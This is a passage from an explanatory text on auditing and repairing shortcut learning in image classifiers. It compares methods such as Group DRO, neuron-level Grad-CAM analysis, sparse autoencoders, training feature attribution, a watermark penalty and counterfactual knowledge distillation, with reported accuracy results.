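A network can represent a shortcut without relying on it. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 43.9%, while one trained with Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 86.3%. Yet a linear classifier could recover gender from the features of both, with 93.2% accuracy for the ordinary network and 92.5% for the other. The influence test matters because an auditor who looked only for a gender direction would find one in both networks and could not tell which network relied on it.

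Conversely, a network may use a shortcut through parts that also have a legitimate role. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) studied photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They made a Grad-CAM map for each neuron near the output and measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the patch.

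Some neurons responded almost only to the patch, and others almost only to the lesion. A third group switched between the two from image to image. Turning off the neurons with more than 70% of their highlighted area on the patch raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on malignant lesions with an added patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. Much of the patch's influence therefore probably passed through the mixed neurons. Le and colleagues had more difficulty finding neurons in vision transformers that responded only to the shortcut. Their score requires an outline of the patch in each image, so it can measure a mark's role only if the mark is already known.

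*Sparse autoencoders* offer another way to separate concepts that share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a list of features, usually longer than the embedding itself, of which only a few are active at once:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Dz + c

Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total activity in z. The rows of W act as decoding directions and the columns of D as encoding directions, so the auditor can inspect and test them the same way as the learned pairs.

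A sparse autoencoder could miss a rare mark because it is trained to rebuild the embedding. If a feature shifts the embedding by a on a share p of patches, leaving it out adds roughly pa² to the average error. A mark with a shift of 10 on 0.2% of patches adds 0.2, while an ordinary feature with a shift of 1 on half of them adds 0.5. When the number of features is limited, training may favour the ordinary feature, even if the mark has more effect on predictions where it appears. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage because it takes the network's predictions into account. They leave an experimental comparison with sparse autoencoders to future work, so the rook result doesn't show which approach is better at isolating a mark.

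### From a wrong prediction to part of a training image

Influence rankings identify whole training images, so the auditor has to guess which part of each image mattered. *Training feature attribution*, the method that Bacha and George developed, adds a heat map of the training image itself. It works in three steps:

1. For a test image and each training image, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights.
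2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient.
3. For a training image with a high or low score, calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

In symbols, if g_test and g_train are the two gradients,

S = (g_test · g_train) ÷ ( ‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖ )

and the heat map is the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. A further training step on that image would also reduce the loss on the test image, so the image is helpful. If the second gradient were (−4, −3), the score would be −0.96 and the image would be harmful. Dividing by the lengths prevents images with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking. Bacha and George found that influence functions often selected such outliers.

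The maps were tested on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each consisting of a test image and an influential training image. Only the highest-scoring pixels of each training image were kept, the rest were replaced with average values, and the network was trained on the result for one step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The highlighted pixels did significantly better than random ones until the share kept reached 70%. The highlighted pixels therefore matter to what the network learns from an image, although this test included no shortcut.

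The method is useful for auditing mainly because the test image needn't contain the mark. In the experiment with cows and red-marked sheep, Bacha and George examined an image of an unmarked sheep that the network had labelled a cow. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, since there was no red square. The most influential training image was of a marked sheep, and Grad-CAM highlighted the square in it. Adebayo and colleagues' engineer, who has only untagged X-rays, could investigate an ordinary error the same way if she also had the training data.

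This single example is weaker evidence than it looks. The sheep in the training set had the square, so a top-ranked sheep would have had one regardless of what the network had learned. Only the map is evidence, and a red square may stand out in a map for any network.

The experiment with the coloured square on CIFAR-10 dogs goes further because it compares networks with different levels of reliance. For each network, Bacha and George chose five ships with the square added and found the ten most harmful training images for each ship. They kept the top 10% of pixels in each map and measured the share that fell inside the square. Both that share and the networks' reliance on the square grew with the square's prevalence.

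A working method should produce this trend, but it could also arise because more of the harmful dog images contain a square for the map to highlight at higher prevalences. Comparing maps of the *same* marked dog across all the networks would remove this problem, as would using a reference network trained with the square equally common on dogs, ships and cars.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

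An auditor who suspects a feature can reduce its influence and test the network on images where the feature no longer matches the class. If accuracy recovers on those images and stays the same on ordinary ones, the diagnosis was probably right. The corrected rook network mostly passed this test. A failed repair is less informative, because the repair may be poor. For example, turning off the neurons that most obviously responded to the coloured patch hardly helped, although the patch was clearly a shortcut for skin lesions.

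Deng and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on ImageNet. They added a synthetic watermark to training images with a probability of 0.5 and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, with and without an extra penalty:

penalty = average over classes of ‖μ_marked − μ_unmarked‖² ÷ d

Here μ_marked and μ_unmarked are the average features of a class's marked and unmarked images, and d is the number of features. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the penalty for that class is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Reducing this penalty makes the network represent marked and unmarked images of a class more alike. To calculate the penalty, the researchers must know which training images carry the watermark.

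| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Watermarked | 52.6% | 75.6% |
| Drawings and other renditions | 36.2% | 36.5% |
| Altered textures | 52.1% | 53.2% |

The penalty almost eliminated the loss from the watermark and had little effect on the other tests. This is good evidence that the network's response to the watermark caused the loss, since a general improvement would have raised the other scores too.

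This result is weaker evidence that the network had learned to associate the watermark with a class. If the researchers marked images regardless of class, the mark carried no information about the label, and the errors could have come from the mark disturbing the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 49% on ImageNet-W, the earlier watermark test, without any extra watermarks in its training data. To confirm a shortcut, the researchers would also need to show that the errors shifted towards a particular class and that the repair stopped this shift.

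A successful repair may also leave the shortcut available for later use. In the hair-colour experiment, adding the penalty to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%, but a linear classifier could still recover gender 72.2% of the time. After 30 more rounds of ordinary training on the original data, worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4%.

### Repair without labels for the mark

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a repair that doesn't require anyone to label the mark. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), repeats these steps:

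1. Alter a training image just enough to change the network's prediction, for example from "serious" to "smiling".
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or another model, whether the real feature has changed.
3. If the face still isn't smiling, add the altered image to the training data with its original label, "serious".
4. Retrain the network.

If the network relies on a copyright tag, the altered images tend to have a different tag but the same expression. The teacher can reject them without knowing in advance that tags are a problem. These images reveal the shortcut and provide the counterexamples needed to repair it.

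The researchers tested CFKD on faces with a copyright tag whose opacity depended on whether the person was smiling, and on tissue slides in which the hospital was a shortcut for cancer. Each test used 1,000 images, with a correlation of 0.96 between the shortcut and the class. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. P-ClArC removes a concept direction from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

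| Method | Labels for the shortcut? | Faces with a tag | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | No | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Random variations from an image generator | No | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 53.0% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 56.3% | 72.6% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| CFKD | No, but it needs a teacher | 79.6% | 78.7% |

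The random variations raised accuracy on the faces by almost 12 points without any information about the tag, so an improvement alone doesn't confirm a diagnosis. CFKD also helped when the tag and the smile were uncorrelated, and Bender and colleagues conclude that some of the gain must come from correcting other, unknown shortcuts. The altered images provide more specific evidence, because the alterations that changed the prediction were to the tag before the repair and to the facial expression afterwards.

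The method's main hidden requirement is a knowledgeable teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer who hasn't identified the mark is unlikely to have. A human teacher also improved the network in a simple task with grey squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's performance to chance, so the benefit depended on the teacher's answers, not just the extra images.

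Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with the four label-based methods in the table under similarly difficult conditions. They ran each label-based method once with correct labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, the heat-map clustering method. CFKD improved the networks most consistently. Both researchers helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

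Bender and colleagues also found that developers may be unable to tell which repaired network is best. When the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, too few of them break the link between the shortcut and the label to give a reliable score. The team instead chooses the network with the highest *feedback accuracy*, the share of its altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the real feature has changed. This method doesn't need labelled images that break the link, but a teacher with the same blind spot as the network would accept the wrong changes.
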